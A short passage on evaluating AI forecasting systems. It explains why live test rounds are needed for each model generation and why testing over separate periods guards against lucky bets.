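Researchers can therefore use an archive to test new methods, but only with old models. To find out whether a method's advantage shrinks as models improve, they need to run a new live round for each generation of models. The older models should forecast again in every round, which is easiest with open-weight models because their developers can't withdraw them. If the tester saves every page and forecast, researchers can use them to develop and screen new methods, and enter only the most promising ones in the next live round.

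Several rounds of testing would also guard against lucky bets. Suppose a system assumed in September 2024 that one party would win the US presidential election, and based all its forecasts for 2025 on that. If it was right, it could have beaten a more careful system on hundreds of questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event affects every round.
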